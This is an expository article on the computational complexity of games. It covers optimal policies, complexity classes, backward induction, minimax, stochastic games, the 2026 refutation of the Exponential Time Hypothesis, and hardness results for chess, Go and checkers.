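# Computational complexity of solving games: why an optimal policy can exist yet be hard to find

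## Finite games, optimal policies and what counts as hard

The computational complexity of games is the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to work out the best way to play a game with exactly stated rules. It is part of both game theory and theoretical computer science. Game theorists have proved that a best way to play exists for very large families of games, but many of their proofs give no usable method for finding it. For some games, computer scientists have since proved that no fast method exists. Chess, for example, has a best way to play, but nobody knows what it is. The same difficulty arises wherever someone has to choose a series of actions against an opponent or against chance, so results about games also apply to planning under uncertainty and to the automatic checking of software.

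### Games, policies and values

In one take-away game, two players start with a heap of 21 counters and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last counter wins. A *position* in this game is everything that matters for the rest of play: the number of counters left and whose turn it is. A *finite game* has finitely many positions and finitely many moves in each, with rules that fix what follows each move and what the players receive. Play in a finite game can still go on forever if the players can return to earlier positions, but this game must end because every move shrinks the heap.

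A *policy*, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule for what a player does in every situation. In the take-away game, a good policy is to leave a multiple of four. From 21, the first player takes one counter and leaves 20. Each time her opponent takes k counters, she takes 4 − k, so she leaves 16, 12, 8, 4 and finally 0. If the heap is a multiple of four on her turn, she cannot leave another multiple of four and may as well take one counter. This policy is *positional*, meaning that it depends only on the current position, not on the history of play or on a coin toss.

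The game is *zero-sum*, since one player's gain is the other's loss, and it has *perfect information*, since both players always see the whole position. Poker is usually zero-sum but does not have perfect information. The *value* of a two-player zero-sum game is the payoff, or winning probability, that one player can guarantee herself and the other can stop her from exceeding. An *optimal policy* guarantees the value. If a win for the player to move counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a heap of 21 has value 1 and a heap of 20 has value 0.

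If a die replaces the opponent and removes one, two or three counters with equal probability, the game becomes a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which is a game with one player and chance but no opponent. With four counters left, the player does best to take one. She then loses only if the die removes all three remaining counters, so she wins with probability 2/3, whereas a competent opponent would always beat her from the same position.

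### Four tasks that go by the name of solving a game

A single proof can show that every game in a whole family has an optimal policy. The proof may work backwards from the final positions, or it may show that an optimal policy exists without constructing one.

Deciding the value means answering a question about one particular game, such as whether the first player can win from 21, and the answer can be a single bit. Computing an optimal policy means producing a rule for choosing moves. In a game that must end, a fast method for finding values is also a fast way to play, because a player can evaluate every position she could move to and pick the best. This method can fail in a game that can return to earlier positions, because a player can move forever among winning positions without ever winning. A policy written as a table with one row per position may also be far too long for any computer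 to store, even when the value is one bit.

Learning an optimal policy from play is a different task, because the learner does not have the rules and must try moves to see what happens. The difficulty depends on how many games she must play as well as on computing time. If some move leads to disaster once in a million tries, a thousand games will probably not reveal it, however fast her computer is.

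### Polynomial time, reductions and classes

Computer scientists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if some fixed power of n bounds its running time. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, or a millisecond on a machine that does a billion steps per second. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps would take the same machine about 4 × 10^13 years. Polynomial time is the usual dividing line between practical and impractical algorithms, though a rough one, since n^50 is also a polynomial.

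P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check, but finding one seems to require something close to trying all the groups. coNP is the class where every "no" has a short, checkable proof. Someone can prove that a logical formula is satisfiable by writing down values of its variables that satisfy it. Goenka and Jhanwar's *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (2026) notes that nobody knows a comparable certificate for the claim that a formula has exactly K solutions, and that one would imply NP = coNP. When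 K = 0, the claim is that the formula has no solution. Some problems, including Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, have short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers.

A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A, so if A has no fast algorithm, neither does B. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Tens of thousands of problems, including the friends problem, are NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all the others.

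Many games seem to lie beyond NP. To claim that the first player wins is to claim that she has a move such that, for every reply, she has a further move such that, for every reply, and so on. A proof has to cover all the replies, and there may be exponentially many. If the game always ends within polynomially many moves, a computer can still explore the lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory. That puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take. If play can last exponentially long, the general method is to tabulate all the positions, and the problem then lies in EXPTIME, where the running time may be 2 raised to a polynomial in n. P lies inside NP and inside coNP, both of those lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME. (The search for an equilibrium among players with different interests, where a solution always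 exists, needs a class of its own, PPAD.)

### Listing the positions or stating the rules

Whether a game counts as hard depends on how the input describes it. An *explicit* description lists every position and move, while a *succinct* one gives short rules that generate them.

A board of n by n squares, each empty, black or white, has 3^(n²) configurations: 19,683 for n = 3, about 3.4 × 10^30 for n = 8 and about 1.7 × 10^172 for n = 19, the size of a Go board. Some may be illegal, but in most board games enough are legal for the list of them to be very long. If the game must end, a computer can find its value by working backwards through the list, in time roughly proportional to the number of moves between configurations. This is fast relative to the size of the list, but far too slow relative to the length of the rules, which might fill a page. At a billion configurations per second, the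 eight-by-eight board alone would take around 10^14 years. So a claim that some type of game can be solved in polynomial time means little unless it specifies whether the game is described by its list of configurations or by its rules.

Short rules make it possible for a game to be hard, but don't guarantee it. A take-away game with a million counters has a million rows in its list, while the number one million takes only 20 binary digits to write. The player to move loses against perfect play exactly when the last two of those digits are zero, which a computer can check immediately without the list. The hard games are those where no such shortcut exists, or where nobody has found one.

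### Hardness with and without assumptions

Some games can be proved hard without relying on unproven assumptions. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve strictly more problems when given sufficiently more time. One problem that needs the extra time is to take the text of a program, run the program on that text for up to 2^n steps, where n is the text's length, and return the opposite answer. This can be done in exponential time. No polynomial-time program can do it, because when given its own text, padded so that it finishes within 2^n steps, it would have to return the opposite of its own answer. Hence P ≠ EXPTIME, and an EXPTIME-complete game has no polynomial-time algorithm.

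Hardness results for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete games are weaker because they depend on unproven assumptions. Since P ≠ EXPTIME, at least one of the inclusions in P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME must be strict, but nobody has proved which. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. PSPACE-hardness requires only P ≠ PSPACE, a safer assumption because it follows from P ≠ NP and could hold even if P = NP. Proofs that avoid these assumptions seem remote. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes unconditional lower bounds for general models of computation as far beyond current techniques.

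P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in all of mathematics. OpenAI had released solutions or progress on 372 open problems in one night that October, but Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of it brought P versus NP any closer to a solution. He believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to live to see a proof. His forecast is less well supported than his belief, since he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs within five years.

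Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives two reasons to believe that P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem. The second, which he finds more persuasive, is that a single such algorithm would put every problem in NP into P. Failed attempts also support other popular hardness conjectures, but refuting one of them would not cause a collapse on that scale. One of those conjectures has now turned out to be false.

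### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its replacement

P ≠ NP would still hold if NP-complete problems took time n^(log n), which is far less than exponential. Researchers who wanted stronger lower bounds therefore assumed more. The input to the problem 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions of the form "x is true" or "x is false". The question is whether some setting of the n variables satisfies every clause. Trying all settings takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn). Better algorithms might reduce the exponent, but not below cn.

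The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that 3-SAT with n variables requires time at least 2^(cn) for some c > 0, is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that beats 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough. Anthropic posted its own a day later in *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits the core idea to an internal Claude model working without human input. Both refutations have proofs in the proof checker Lean. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the running time as 2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)) for a constant C, up to polynomial factors. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis implies ETH, so it is also false. By November 28 there was a simpler argument, which Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

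None of this makes 3-SAT easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the better of OpenAI's two versions is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method so that it overtakes the best earlier algorithms on one sparse kind of formula at about 2^420 clauses, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

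Proofs that a game is NP-hard, PSPACE-complete or EXPTIME-complete still hold, because they never used ETH. The claims that relied on ETH were more specific lower bounds on the exponential time needed to solve a game. Most of these survive in a slightly weaker form, because the new exponent is still nearly n. It grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, but faster than n^c for any fixed c below 1, such as n^0.99.

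Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, therefore propose returning to an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. SH holds that no algorithm can decide whether a formula of length L, with clauses of any size, is satisfiable in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues proved that SH is equivalent to the corresponding statement about 3-SAT and its number of variables, which others had begun to call Weak ETH. They also give a rule for converting old results. Suppose a reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into a game whose description has length N, where N is about s². ETH would have excluded any algorithm for the game whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √N. SH excludes exponents such as N^0.49 and N^0.499, but not √N / log N.

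The rule also covers reductions that produce very large games. If a formula of size s becomes a game of size N ≈ 2^√s, ETH gave a lower bound of roughly N^(log N) on the running time, and SH still rules out a running time of N^((log N)^0.99). Some lower bounds for approximating the best equilibrium of a two-player game have this form, so SH still implies that polynomial time is not enough for that problem.

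SH gives less support to claims that an algorithm is exactly the best possible. It allows an exponent of s / log s, as Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* notes, so it cannot distinguish running times whose exponents differ by a logarithmic factor. For instance, under ETH, trying all k^k ways to pick one vertex from each row of a k-by-k grid is essentially the best way to look for k mutually connected vertices, but SH does not rule out a much faster method that takes time 2^k. Szeider has proposed keeping the k^k bound as a separate hypothesis, while Molter recovers several other bounds from a standard assumption about searching for small groups of mutually connected vertices in large networks.

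Researchers disagree about how far to trust SH. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) calls the reasonableness of Weak ETH "itself open to debate". SH has stood for 36 years, but ETH stood for 27 and most of the field built on it. There is some evidence that the new techniques will not break SH. Majdoddin proved that one restricted family of algorithms modelled on Anthropic's cannot reach a running time of 2^(n^(1−c)) for any fixed c > 0, though an algorithm outside that family might. As a fallback, Brunner and colleagues suggest assuming only that the exponent is at least some fixed positive power of L, however small. That would still rule out quasipolynomial algorithms, with running times such as n^(log n), for every NP-complete problem.

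## How the existence of an optimal policy is proved

A proof that an optimal policy exists sometimes contains a method for computing one. Backward induction contains a complete method, John Nash's argument for the board game Hex contains none, and the other classical proofs fall between these two.

### Working backwards from the end

In one game with nine positions, the maximizer, who wants a large payoff, moves first and goes to either B or C, where the minimizer moves. At B, he ends the game by choosing whether her payoff is 3 or 8. At C, he can either end the game with a payoff of 5 or toss a fair coin to decide whether she gets 2 or 10.

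Backward induction works from the end of the game to the start. The coin toss is worth (2 + 10)/2 = 6. B is worth 3, because he would pick the smaller of 3 and 8, and C is worth 5, the smaller of 5 and 6. She picks the larger of 3 and 5, so the value of the game is 5 and her optimal policy is to go to C. She then gets at least 5 on average whatever he does, and he can keep her average from exceeding 5 by choosing 3 at B and 5 at C. The same argument, repeated level by level, works for every tree of finite depth, so every such game has a value and both players have optimal positional policies.

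This proof is also an algorithm. It examines each of the eight moves once, so its running time is linear in the size of the tree. The tree can be much bigger than the list of positions, because different lines of play often reach the same position. The take-away game with 21 counters has 223,317 lines of play but only 22 heap sizes. Labelling each position once avoids the repeated work, but the list of positions may still be exponentially longer than the rules.

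Backward induction seems to appear first in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, though textbooks often credit it to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo allowed play to go on forever, counted endless play as a draw, and mainly wanted to know how quickly a player in a winning position can force the win. He claimed that she never needs more moves than there are positions. He argued that if a position came up twice, she could have played the first time as she did the second time and won sooner. Dénes König objected in 1927 that her opponent need not play the same way both times, and László Kalmár fixed the proof a year or so later.

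Kalmár characterized White's winning positions as the smallest set closed under two rules. A position belongs to the set if White is to move and some move leads into the set, or if Black is to move and every move leads into it. A computer can build this set in rounds, starting with the positions where White has already won and adding in each round the positions that the two rules allow. After r rounds it has found exactly the positions from which White can force a win within r moves. Every round but the last adds at least one position, which gives Zermelo's bound. White's policy is to always move to a position added in an earlier round, so she cannot keep moving between winning positions forever without winning. The same procedure finds Black's winning positions, and the rest are draws.

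With some bookkeeping, this takes about as long as working backwards through a game that must end. That is infeasible for chess, and Zermelo himself called the number of possible continuations a "practically insurmountable obstacle".

### Strategy stealing

In Hex, Red and Blue take turns colouring the cells of a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. Red wins by connecting top to bottom with a red path, and Blue by connecting left to right with a blue one. When the board is full, exactly one player has a winning path, so there are no draws. Backward induction therefore implies that one of the players has a winning policy. Nash observed that it must be the first player.

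Suppose the second player had a winning policy. The first player could colour any cell, then follow that policy as if she were the second player, with the board reflected to match her colour. If the policy called for a cell she already owned, she would colour another cell instead. An extra cell of her own colour cannot hurt her, so she would win. The two players cannot both win the same game, so the second player has no winning policy.

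The argument determines the value of Hex on a board of any size, but it does not identify a good move. The step of colouring "any cell at all" is not advice on how to play, because it occurs only under an assumption that the argument shows to be false.

In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) investigated whether the winning move can be extracted from arguments of this kind. One of their two results concerns poset games, which are played on a finite set of elements, some of which lie below others. On each turn a player removes one element and everything below it, and a player who faces an empty set loses. If some element m lies below all the others, the first player can win, by a strategy-stealing argument. Either removing m alone wins, or the opponent has a winning reply x. In the second case, the first player could have removed x at the start, which would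 also have removed m and left the same position.

If a new element m is added below everything in an arbitrary poset game P, the first player can always win the enlarged game, but finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard. Removing m alone leaves the opponent to move first in P, so this move wins exactly when the first player loses P. In that case it is also the only winning move, because any other move removes m as well and leaves a position that the opponent can win. Anyone who could always find a winning move in the enlarged game could therefore decide who wins P, a problem that Daniel Grier had proved PSPACE-complete.

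Bodwin and Grossman proved the same for a class of symmetric games that includes Hex, by building a new game around two copies of a partly played Hex board. Neither result covers Hex played from an empty board, where the only input is the size of the board. A PSPACE-hardness proof for a problem with so few possible inputs would settle major open questions about complexity classes.

### Simultaneous choices

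Backward induction needs somebody to move last. When both players choose at the same moment, nobody does. Suppose that the maximizer picks a row of this table while the minimizer picks a column, and that he then pays her the entry where they meet:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

If she always plays Bottom, she gets at least 1, and no other fixed row guarantees more. If he always plays Right, he pays at most 2, and no other fixed column guarantees less. They can close this gap by randomizing. If she plays Top with probability 1/4, she gets 1.5 on average against either column. If he plays each column with probability 1/2, he pays 1.5 on average against either row. The value of the game is therefore 1.5, and both players must randomize to guarantee it.

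Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that every finite table has such a value. The most that the row player can guarantee with a randomized choice equals the least to which the column player can hold her. Each player's problem is a linear program, which means optimizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. If she plays Top with probability p and Bottom with probability q, she wants to

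maximize u subject to 3p + q ≥ u, 2q ≥ u, p + q = 1 and p, q ≥ 0.

If he plays Left with probability x and Right with probability y, he wants to

minimize v subject to 3x ≤ v, x + 2y ≤ v, x + y = 1 and x, y ≥ 0.

These linear programs are duals of each other. The duality theorem states that two dual programs have the same optimal value whenever both have solutions. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) explains that the minimax theorem follows immediately from this. Leonid Khachiyan gave a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs in 1979, so this proof also provides a way to solve the game in polynomial time.

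The converse, that the minimax theorem implies linear programming duality, took longer to prove. In October 1947 George Dantzig described his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that duality was equivalent to the minimax theorem. Dantzig's derivation of duality from the minimax theorem, published in 1951, needed an extra assumption about the solution of the game. Von Stengel shows that this assumption amounts to a lemma from which duality follows without any game. Ilan Adler repaired the derivation in 2013. He also showed how an algorithm for games of this type can solve any linear program or certify that it has no optimum, so the two problems are equally hard up to a polynomial factor.

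All this assumes that somebody has written out the table. A game with many turns can also be represented as a table, with a row for each of the maximizer's policies and a column for each of the minimizer's, so the minimax theorem covers every finite game of bounded length, including poker. But if the maximizer has 100 positions with two moves in each, the table has 2^100 rows. The theorem still applies, but the linear program is far too large to write down.

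### Shapley's value equations

If play has no fixed limit, the players have infinitely many policies that depend on the history, and the table becomes infinite. Von Neumann's theorem therefore did not directly cover the games that *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced. In these games, each move brings a payoff and leads to a random next position, and the game stops after each move with at least some fixed positive probability. A common variant multiplies the payoff of a move made after k earlier moves by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. This is as if the game continued after each move with probability γ.

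Suppose first that the players take turns. A move a at position s pays the maximizer r(s, a) and leads to position t with probability p(t | s, a). If v(t) is the value of position t, then the move is worth

r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(t | s, a) · v(t),

where the sum runs over all positions t. The value v(s) must equal the maximum of this expression over the available moves if s belongs to the maximizer, and the minimum if it belongs to the minimizer. That gives one equation for each position, with the unknown values on both sides.

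Here is an example with γ = 1/2. At A, the maximizer can stay and collect 1, or go to B and collect nothing. At B, the minimizer can pay 6 and return to A, or pay 5 and stay. The equations are

v(A) = max(1 + v(A)/2, v(B)/2)
v(B) = min(6 + v(A)/2, 5 + v(B)/2)

and their solution is v(A) = 4, v(B) = 8. The maximizer should go to B and the minimizer should return to A.

The proof that such equations always have exactly one solution uses the operation T, which takes any list of numbers v, one for each position, and computes the right-hand sides. The distance between two lists is the largest difference in any entry, known as the maximum norm. If v and w are at distance d, replacing v by w changes the weighted average for each move by at most d, and so changes the move's worth by at most γd after discounting. The largest and smallest worths at each position then also change by at most γd, so Tv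 and Tw are at most γd apart. Since γ < 1, T is a *contraction*, a map that brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor.

Applying T repeatedly therefore takes shrinking steps and converges to some list v* with Tv* = v*. This solution is unique, because T shrinks the distance between any two different lists but would leave the distance between two solutions unchanged. This is Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem. In the example, starting from (0, 0) gives (1, 5), (2.5, 6.5), (3.25, 7.25) and (3.625, 7.625), so the largest error falls from 8 to 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The minimizer's better move seems to be to stay and pay 5 in the first step, but from the second step on it is to return.

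The last step is to show that v* gives the values of the game. Suppose the maximizer follows a positional policy that always chooses a move attaining the maximum in the value equations for v*. Whatever the minimizer does, even if his moves depend on the whole history, the expected sum of her discounted payoff over the first k moves and γ^k times v* at the position then reached is at least v*(s). As k grows, the γ^k term goes to zero, so her expected total is at least v*(s). By the same argument, the minimizer has a positional policy that keeps her expected total at or below v*(s).

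Shapley's own games had simultaneous moves, which require a one-line change:

v(s) = val[ r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ p(t | s, a, b) · v(t) ],

where val is the minimax value of the table with a row for each of her moves a and a column for each of his moves b. The contraction proof still works, because changing every entry of a table by at most d changes its value by at most d. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, works through this version with stopping probabilities. If every payoff is at most M in size and the game stops after each move with probability at least σ, everything after the first k moves is worth at most (1 − σ)^k · M/σ. The optimal policies still depend only on the current position, but the players may have to randomize there.

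Shapley's proof gives a method for approximating the values, but it is slow when γ is very close to 1. Fast methods for turn-based games with such γ appeared only in 2026. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) gave one in October, and a polynomial-time algorithm followed in November.

### Play without discounting

The proof fails when γ = 1 because T may leave distances unchanged. If a player can stay at a position forever for no payoff, the equation for that position can reduce to v = v, which every number satisfies. In 1957, Dean Gillette studied undiscounted games that use the long-run average payoff per move instead of a discounted total. He argued that both players have optimal positional policies when the game has perfect information, but his proof contained an error, which Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman corrected in 1969.

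Their argument lets the discount factor γ approach 1. If both players fix positional policies, the discounted payoff from each position is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different ratios of this kind can cross at only finitely many values of γ, and there are finitely many pairs of positional policies. So beyond some threshold the comparisons between pairs stop changing, and a pair that is optimal there stays optimal as γ approaches 1. That pair is also optimal for the long-run average payoff, which is the limit of (1 − γ) times the discounted total.

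Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, calculated how close to 1 is close enough. For n positions, with payoffs and probabilities given as fractions whose numerators and denominators are at most M in size, it suffices that

γ ≥ 1 − 1/((n!)² · 2^(2n+3) · M^(2n²)).

For n = 10 and M = 2, the gap between this bound and 1 is less than 10^(−80). Writing the bound as a fraction takes fewer than 600 binary digits, so translating the game into a discounted one is quick. Applying T repeatedly to the discounted game would be useless in practice, because each step might shrink the error by less than one part in 10^80.

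The theorem requires perfect information. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that undiscounted games with simultaneous moves also have values, which *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (2012) describes as the central theorem about such games. But in some of them no policy guarantees the value exactly, though a player can get as close to it as she likes.

Positional policies help computation mainly by making the search finite. *Solving simple stochastic games with few coin toss positions* (Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2018) defines simple stochastic games so that a player has two moves at each of her positions. With n positions she has 2^n positional policies, or about 10^30 for n = 100. Testing a single policy is much easier because, as Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, once one player fixes a policy, the other faces a Markov decision process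 (MDP).

### Why one player is easy and two are harder

An MDP with n positions also has exponentially many positional policies, but nobody has to search through them, because a linear program finds the best one. Suppose that the player is a maximizer with discount factor γ. The program is to minimize the sum of all v(s) subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(t | s, a) · v(t)

for every position s and every move a. It has one variable for each position and one inequality for each move, so its size is close to that of the explicit description.

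Minimizing the sum works because the true values, v*, are the smallest numbers that satisfy the inequalities. If a list v satisfies them all, applying T cannot raise any entry, and neither can applying it again, since smaller inputs to T never give larger outputs. Repeated use of T leads to v*, so every entry of v is at least as large as the corresponding entry of v*. Since v* also satisfies the inequalities, it is the list with the smallest sum. An optimal policy then picks, at each position, a move whose inequality holds with equality. If only the minimizer is present, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed and the sum maximized.

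Without discounting, some values must be fixed before the linear program is solved. Zielonka (2018), in *Simple Stochastic Games*, considers a minimizer who loses a certain amount if play reaches one of several terminal positions, and nothing if it never does. He first finds the positions from which the minimizer can avoid the terminals forever and sets their values to 0. Otherwise, two positions that lead to each other could have the same arbitrarily large value without violating any inequality. A linear program then gives the remaining values, as before.

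When both players are present, the equations contain maxima and minima. The maximizer's positions give inequalities with ≥ and the minimizer's give inequalities with ≤. A list that satisfies them all can lie above the true values at some positions and below them at others, so the true values are no longer the smallest or the largest solution. In the example with A and B, the inequalities are

v(A) ≥ 1 + v(A)/2, v(A) ≥ v(B)/2, v(B) ≤ 6 + v(A)/2, v(B) ≤ 5 + v(B)/2.

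Minimizing v(A) + v(B) sends v(B) to minus infinity, and maximizing it sends v(A) to plus infinity. Minimizing v(A) − v(B) gives the correct values, v(A) = 4 and v(B) = 8. But if the game has three identical copies of B, minimizing v(A) minus the values of all three copies gives 8 for A and 10 for each copy, although the true values are still 4 and 8. This happens because raising v(A) from 4 to 8 adds 4 to the objective but lets the value of each copy rise by 2, which subtracts 6.

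There is always a linear objective whose minimum gives the true values. It is the sum, over all positions, of the gap between the two sides of an optimal move's inequality. These gaps are never negative, and their sum is zero only at the true values. But writing down this objective requires knowing an optimal move at every position, which is what the program was supposed to find.

This failure shows only that this particular linear program does not solve the two-player game, not that the game is hard. Zielonka's notes describe an alternative that goes back to Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp. The method starts with a positional policy for the maximizer, uses the one-player linear program to find the minimizer's best reply, and switches the maximizer's choices wherever the resulting values show a better move. It repeats the last two steps until no switch improves the policy. Each round takes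 polynomial time, so the total running time depends on the number of rounds.

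## Games with short rules and astronomically many positions

All the algorithms described so far, from backward induction to Hoffman and Karp's method, work through a list of positions. When a page of rules generates exponentially many positions, no computer can store the list, so a fast method would have to work without it. Researchers have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve chess, checkers or Go when the games are generalized to boards of any size.

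### Playing a formula

A *quantified Boolean formula* is a statement about variables that are either true or false, such as

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

A statement that begins ∃x ∀y ∃z and continues with three clauses means that there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, some value of z makes all three clauses true. Two players can turn this into a game by setting the variables from left to right. The first player sets x and z, which are marked ∃ ("there is"), and the second sets y, which is marked ∀ ("for every"). The first player wins if every clause is true, and otherwise the second player wins. The statement is true exactly when the first player has a winning policy.

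She should make x true. If she made it false, he would make y false and break the first clause. Once x is true, the first clause holds. The other two both hold when exactly one of y and z is true. She moves last, so she sets z to the opposite of whatever he chose for y. If she had to set z before he set y, he could copy her choice and break one of the last two clauses. She would then lose, even though three of the eight settings satisfy every clause.

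Her policy in this game fits in a sentence, but longer formulas may need far longer policies. If the players take turns choosing values for 100 variables, he could have made any of 2^49 (more than 500 trillion) sequences of choices before her last move.

Those 100 variables have about 10^30 possible settings, but a computer can check them one at a time, storing only the current values and a few bits of partial results for each variable. Deciding the winner is therefore in PSPACE, as it is for every game that ends after polynomially many moves.

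In 1973 Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, which makes it PSPACE-complete. The reduction starts from an arbitrary computation that uses s bits of memory. A snapshot of the whole computer is about s bits long, so there are roughly 2^s possible snapshots. A computation that runs for more steps than that must have repeated a snapshot, so it will never finish. The computation therefore ends in "yes" exactly when its first snapshot leads to a "yes" snapshot within about 2^s steps.

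The players settle this by repeated halving. The first player, who claims the answer is "yes", writes down the snapshot at the halfway point, and her opponent picks the half he doubts. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about s rounds they disagree about a single step, which a short formula can check. If her claim is true, she can win by writing down the real snapshots. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, so he can always pick a false half.

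The formula has about s² + s variables, where s is the number of bits in a snapshot of the computation. They encode the first player's snapshots and the second player's choices of which half of the computation to check. For s = 1,000, roughly a million variables describe a computation that may take 10^301 steps. The formula stays this short because the second player must choose one half each time. If the first player had to prove every step, she would have to write down all 2^s snapshots.

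### When play can last exponentially long

The formula game ends once the players have set every variable. In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer worked out what happens without such a limit. They studied *alternating machines*, computers in which one of two players chooses the next move at certain steps. The machine answers "yes" if the first player can force that answer.

"Alternation" (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) proved that an alternating machine with polynomial time can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that one with polynomial memory and unlimited time can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. So if play can last exponentially long, a game with short rules can be as hard as anything in EXPTIME.

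Kalmár's construction already shows that such games can be solved in exponential time. Proving the lower bound requires a game that can represent any computation of 2^n steps. Halving no longer works because such a computation may use about 2^n bits of memory, too many for the first player to write down even one snapshot.

The game uses a grid with one row for each step of the computation and one column for each memory cell. In a standard model of a computer, the content of a cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier. The first player claims that a cell in the last row contains "yes". She then states the contents of the three cells above it, which must lead to "yes" under the machine's rules, and her opponent challenges one of the three. She states the contents of the three cells above the challenged cell, and they continue this way up to the top row, where the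 players compare her claim with the input.

If her first claim is true, she can tell the truth in every round. If it is false, at least one of her three statements in every round is false, so he can always challenge a false one. The game may last 2^n rounds, but a position consists of a row number, a column number and a claim about one cell, which together take little more than 2n bits.

Since P ≠ EXPTIME, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every game of this kind. The lower bound is much higher than polynomial. For example, if a reduction turns a computation of 2^n steps into a game whose description has length N = n², then solving such games takes about 2^√N time.

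Leonid Levin's lecture notes, *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), describe a simple game called Linear Chess. Two armies, the weak and the shy, fill a single row of cells, with the weak on the left. Only the two pieces that meet at the border fight. The shy piece wins if they have the same sex, and the weak piece wins otherwise. The winning side replaces the losing piece with one of its own, chosen from a fixed table of permitted replacements. The border can move back and forth for a very long time, since a row of ten cells has about 10^22 positions. Levin proves that solving Linear Chess takes exponential time by translating a more artificial game into it.

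### Chess, Go and other board games

Stockmeyer and Chandra had already found formula games of this harder type in 1979. In one, each player owns half of the variables and may flip one each turn. The first player to make the formula true wins. Because players can flip variables back, play can last exponentially long, and the game is EXPTIME-complete. According to the survey *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), researchers at that time knew that Go and checkers problems were PSPACE-hard but had not proved either game complete for any class.

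That changed within five years. The hardness proofs construct board positions that force the players to play out a simpler game already known to be hard, such as a formula game.

| Game on an n-by-n board | What limits the length of play | Complexity | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Every move fills a cell for good | PSPACE-complete | Stefan Reisch, 1981 |
| Chess without a draw rule | Nothing, since pieces can move back and forth | EXPTIME-complete | Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, 1981 |
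| Go with the basic ko rule | Nothing, since captures reopen points | EXPTIME-complete | J. M. Robson, 1983 |
| Checkers without a draw rule | Nothing, since kings can move back and forth | EXPTIME-complete | J. M. Robson, 1984 |

In each case the input is an arbitrary position, and the question is whether the player to move can win. When chess is extended to a larger board, each side keeps one king but has more of the other pieces. *A Note on Hardness Frameworks and Computational Complexity of Xiangqi and Janggi* (2019) lists similar EXPTIME-completeness proofs for shogi and xiangqi, the Japanese and Chinese relatives of chess.

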